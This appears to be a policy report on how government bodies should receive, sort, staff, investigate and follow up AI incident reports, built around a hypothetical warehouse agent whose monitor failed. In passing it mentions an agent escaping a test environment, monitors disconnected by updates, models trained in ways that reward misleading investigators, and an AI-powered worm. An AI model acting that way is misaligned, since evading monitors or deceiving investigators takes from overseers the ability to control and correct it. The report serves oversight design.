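| Step | In the warehouse case | What the office needs |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Confirm that the notice is genuine and that someone answers the contact number | A duty officer at all hours; an encrypted portal with a phone line as backup |
| Sorting | Rate the notice urgent, because the agent may have entered other systems | Written rating rules; an engineer on call who understands agents |
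| Warning | Tell cybersecurity agencies which network addresses to look for | Current contacts at home and abroad; permission to share the details |
| Investigation | Compare the agent's logs with the warehouse's | People who can read both kinds of log; a lawyer; isolated storage for evidence |
| Repair | Get a date for the new gateway, then see its test results | A register of promised repairs; authority to ask for proof |
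| Lessons | Advise other developers to check that software updates don't disconnect their monitors | A technical writer; contacts on every developer's safety staff |
| Publication | Add the incident to the yearly figures | An analyst; a database with consistent categories |

The warning has to go out long before the investigation ends. The company in this case doesn't learn why its monitor failed until March, but other possible victims need the agent's network addresses on the first day.

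When authorities sort reports, they should first ask whether the danger is still growing and whether anyone outside the company could reduce it immediately, rather than how much harm has already been done. A stolen copy of a model that hasn't yet hurt anyone is more urgent than a broken wrist caused by an agent that is now switched off.

The sorter also has to decide which specialists should see the report. Hoefer explains that the federal guidance distinguishes control incidents, where the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or its data is the target. The warehouse case is both, so it needs an AI engineer and someone who knows industrial equipment. The visa forms case was only a control incident, so there was no intruder for a security team to find.

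Keeping one duty officer available at all times takes five or six people, because a year has 8,760 hours and one employee works about 1,600 of them after leave and training. A small AI office can't spare that many, but an emergency agency already has staff awake at night. California's emergency agency, for example, runs a 24-hour warning center that takes reports of chemical spills. Its staff could take the first call about an AI incident if they had a short script and the phone number of an engineer to wake.

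### Who receives the reports now

| Recipient | Staff and budget for this work | Incident reports received | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Two positions, $618,000 a year (proposed) | No public count | Can't sue; the Attorney General can |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | No public figures | Duty starts 1 January 2027 | Can write rules and charge fees; the attorney general sues for the main penalties |
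| Illinois emergency agency and Attorney General | No public figures | Duty starts 1 January 2027 | The Attorney General can sue |
| EU AI Office | No public figures for incident reports | No public count | Can demand documents, test models, require changes and fine |
| Federal process under Emil Michael | No public figures | No public count | No reporting law behind it, but the government can use export controls |

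The governor's 2026–27 budget proposal would give California's Office of Emergency Services, which reads the reports, two positions for this work out of 1,914 across the office, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, would get eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year to implement the law.

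Two people can still do useful work if they have the right skills. Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify* with Ziosi, now works at the office. The report lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape California's management of AI risk for years.

The office's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027. The state's register entry for it, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, doesn't yet list a filed report. The office has a poor record with deadlines. LAist's *Why California is years late on mandated disaster reports* found that more than 100 legally required reports on past disasters were years overdue. An AI summary should be much easier to write than a study of a wildfire, but legislators will probably have to ask for it.

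New York is putting its AI office inside a large regulator, the Department of Financial Services. In September 2025, the department had 1,390 staff and a budget of $360.8 million and oversaw more than 3,000 financial institutions, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Developers will help pay for the AI office, so it can grow with less money from the state's general budget.

The department has built a specialist team before. Its head, Kaitlin Asrow, told the New York State Assembly that the department had tripled the staff of its virtual currency team while she led it. Hiring may be harder this time, because most people who can interpret a frontier agent's logs work for the companies New York will oversee.

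The new office's name is unclear. In January 2026 Governor Hochul proposed a central office for digital safety called DIGIT, but JD Supra's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* found no details of its structure or authority. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) names DIGIT as the agency that will enforce the RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes only an office within the financial regulator. Companies should confirm where to send a notice before the duty starts in January.

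In Illinois, incident reports go to both the emergency agency and the Attorney General, and each could assume that the other has called the company. The two should agree in advance that the emergency agency handles the danger and makes the first call.

The federal process is the least settled. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. Michael is designing the reporting system, but *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the task force has no statutory authority. In November, NIST still listed sharing incident information as an area for future work.

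### How many people the work would take

Suppose the law required developers to report near misses as well as harm events, and 20 harm events occurred each year. At the high estimate of 300 near misses for each harm event, an authority would also receive 6,000 near-miss reports a year. Assume each harm event takes 200 hours of calls, warnings and follow-up, and a full review of a near miss takes three hours.

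The harm events would take 4,000 hours and the near misses 18,000. At 1,600 hours per employee, the authority would need 14 people, seven times as many as California proposed.

The choice of sorting rule changes this a great deal. Suppose 60 of the 6,000 near misses warn of something grave and would always be recognized in a full review. A trained reader who spends ten minutes on each report picks the most worrying tenth, which includes 48 of the 60.

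| Rule for near misses | Total hours, with harm events | Staff | Grave warnings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every report in full | 22,000 | 13.8 | 60 |
| Read each for ten minutes, then review the worrying tenth in full | 6,800 | 4.3 | 48 |
| Review a random tenth in full | 5,800 | 3.6 | About 6 |
| Don't collect them | 4,000 | 2.5 | 0 |

The ten-minute reading cuts the staff needed by more than two-thirds and still finds 80% of the grave warnings. It requires less than one more employee than a random sample and finds about eight times as many of them. But a reader who doesn't understand AI agents might choose little better than chance, so an office with money for only a few people should hire ones who do.

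If AI produces 30 near misses for every harm event, the office would need fewer than four people to review every report in full. California's two positions are probably enough under the current state definitions, which leave out most near misses.

Even the most expensive option would cost little compared with the industry's revenue. California's proposal works out at $309,000 per position, so 14 people would cost about $4.3 million a year, or about $720,000 each if split between six large developers. The staff numbers leave out night cover and long investigations, but refusing reports of near misses because of the cost of reading them isn't justified.

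### Regulators and bodies that can't punish

An authority that can fine companies can also make them answer questions and fix what failed, but people who fear a fine will report less to it. This is why confidential aviation reports go to NASA instead of the regulator.

However, a body that can't punish can still compel cooperation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, can't fine a company or write a safety rule, but it can subpoena evidence. It lets manufacturers and airlines help establish the facts, because they know the equipment, but bars their lawyers and insurers from the investigation. Plaintiffs suing for damages can use the underlying facts as evidence, but not the NTSB's conclusions.

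None of the bodies that will receive AI reports has this combination of powers. California's Office of Emergency Services most resembles the NTSB because it can't sue. But SB 53 lets it send incident reports to other state agencies, and the section on reports gives it no power to demand evidence. A company may therefore be as guarded with the office as with a prosecutor, while the office has to accept whatever the company tells it.

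The federal process has a similar trust problem. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against uncooperative companies. The threat may lead companies to promptly report serious incidents that the government would probably hear about anyway, but it is unlikely to encourage an engineer to voluntarily report a near miss to a system that Michael designed.

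If mandatory and voluntary reports went to separate bodies, companies and witnesses would need to know which to contact, and in an emergency they might choose wrongly.

The Coast Guard's National Response Center solves this problem for oil and chemical spills. Someone who discovers a spill makes one federal report, and the center's watch officers pass it to the federal and state agencies responsible for that place and substance. The center doesn't clean up the spill or decide who should pay for it.

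A similar center for AI could take the warehouse company's notice once and send it to New York, California and the EU. It would need strict routing rules so that a voluntary near-miss report didn't also go to an attorney general. The states and the EU would each have to agree that a report to the center satisfies their laws. Until then, the center could still forward warnings to victims and agencies that would otherwise not receive them.

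### The case for independent investigation

GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The Hugging Face breach led to limited, voluntary investigations, which found concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. Neither California nor the EU requires an outside investigation.

OpenAI's account didn't say how hard the test environment was to escape, and an outside investigator could have asked. OpenAI would rather explain what happened by its agents' remarkable abilities than by a badly secured test, while an outsider has less reason to prefer either explanation.

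Investigations face serious practical objections, starting with cost. If five people spent four months on each case, three investigations a year would take five full-time staff, and ten would take about 17, more than the whole reading team in the most expensive option above. A law could limit investigations to incidents that harmed outsiders, failures that a company had already claimed to have fixed, and near-catastrophes.

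People with the right skills also tend to have worked for a developer, and may want to again. Matias and Zhang call for strong standards for documenting and minimizing conflicts of interest. For example, investigators could be required to wait a year before taking a job at a company they had investigated.

Secrecy is easier to manage, because investigators could work at the company, examining the logs, the safeguards and perhaps the model, and publish only their findings.

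Delay is harder to avoid. NTSB investigations usually take one to two years, and by then a developer would have replaced the model. The board partly deals with this by publishing preliminary facts, usually within about a month, and by issuing urgent recommendations before the investigation ends. An investigator of AI incidents could do the same, and the company shouldn't wait for the final report before making repairs. Findings about staffing or access rules would still be useful after the model was replaced.

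Unlike an aircraft, an AI model may mislead the people investigating it. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that no reliable method exists to minimize this. An investigator should therefore treat a model's explanation of its own behavior as a lead and check it against the logs.

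### Repairs, lessons and yearly summaries

Someone also has to follow up on repairs, as GovAI recommends. In the warehouse case, the authority would note in March that the new gateway had passed its tests and ask for the results. It would check again in June, because a routine software change caused the original failure and another could cause it again.

The AI Office can require a developer to reduce a risk. California's reporting section gives its emergency office no equivalent power, so the office could only ask the developer to act, or pass the report to an agency that can do more. Public pressure could partly make up for this. The NTSB can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but it publishes each one and whether it considers the response acceptable. An AI authority could publish a list of overdue repairs once the details would no longer help attackers.

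The EU doesn't require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry, according to GovAI. An authority's alert would also reach developers outside the Frontier Model Forum. It could describe the failure, the test that reveals it and the fix in one page, without naming the company.

Authorities can learn some things only from many reports. Hoefer points out that a large collection can show which safeguards catch failures and which alarming events rarely lead to harm. If 200 reports showed that one kind of test behavior had never come close to hurting anyone, the authority could stop asking for reports of it and spend the time on something else.

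California's yearly summary to the legislature and the governor won't do this unless the office goes beyond the anonymized totals that the law requires. The office could add figures on its own work, such as how many reports it received, how quickly it replied, how many warnings it sent and how many repairs it checked. These wouldn't identify a company, except perhaps in a year with very few incidents, and legislators could use them to see whether two people were enough for the work.

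### Reports from users and the public

The victims of several incidents in 2026 had no obvious place to report what an AI system had done to them. In California, Cal OES now accepts confidential reports from the public through the same portal that developers use. New York must create a similar channel.

Both channels suit companies better than the public. The law's form includes questions about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The warehouse manager could describe the ventilation failure but couldn't answer either question. A public form should cover what happened, when, and what evidence the person still has, and the office should decide the legal classification.

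California's office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review reports from the public. The yearly summary covers only incidents the office has reviewed, so it leaves out public reports that nobody reads. The time needed is a weak reason not to read them. If 2,000 people each sent one report in a year and each report took five minutes to read, the work would take 167 hours, about a tenth of one employee's working year. Many reports would be mistaken or trivial, but one good report could reveal an incident that the developer never noticed.

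Wei and Heim describe an emergency room study that shows the value of having several sources. Healthcare providers identified most new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers found others. Pesticide reports come from even more sources, including farm workers, poison control centers, doctors and laboratories, because the harm can appear far from the manufacturer.

Users will often complain to the company first. Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, notes that many companies already collect user complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws without calling them incidents (2026, in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). A law could require companies to search these records for possible incidents, which would cost them less than setting up a second complaints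 system.

### Harms that frontier developers can't see

Matias and Zhang argue that reporting limited to frontier developers will miss much of the danger. Once people can download a model, its developer can't see what they do with it. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If criminals released such a worm, the developer of the underlying model might not find out until the attack was publicly reported.

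A threshold based on training compute is also a poor measure of what an agent can do. A small model with access to a hospital's records and permission to change them may be more dangerous than a large one that only answers questions. Hundreds of thousands of agent tools were available by early 2026. Matias and Zhang would decide who must report based on how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. They would extend reporting along the whole supply chain, from the model's developer to the business that deploys the agent.

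The gap is real, although the worm was a demonstration and doesn't show how often such attacks happen. Their criteria would be harder to apply because autonomy is harder to measure than computing power. A wide duty to report could also overwhelm the recipient. If 200,000 agent tools each produced one report a year, spending ten minutes reading each report would take 21 full-time staff, not counting any investigation.

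A government could start by requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to report only serious harm involving AI agents that can change records, move money or control equipment. Existing regulators of those industries could receive the reports and pass the details about the AI to a central office. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) supports building a system in stages like this and argues that it doesn't necessarily need a large new agency.

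McGregor would begin with AI security incidents, because governments already know how to collect security data and companies object less to records that don't look like evidence for a lawsuit. But a system limited to security incidents would have missed the visa forms and the false police tip. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would define a wider range of terms, including failures, hazards and misuse, and create a path to federal reporting.

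Businesses and developers can't report a criminal's use of a downloaded model if they don't know about it. To learn of those cases, the authority depends on victims, security researchers and internet providers, who need a public reporting channel that someone monitors.
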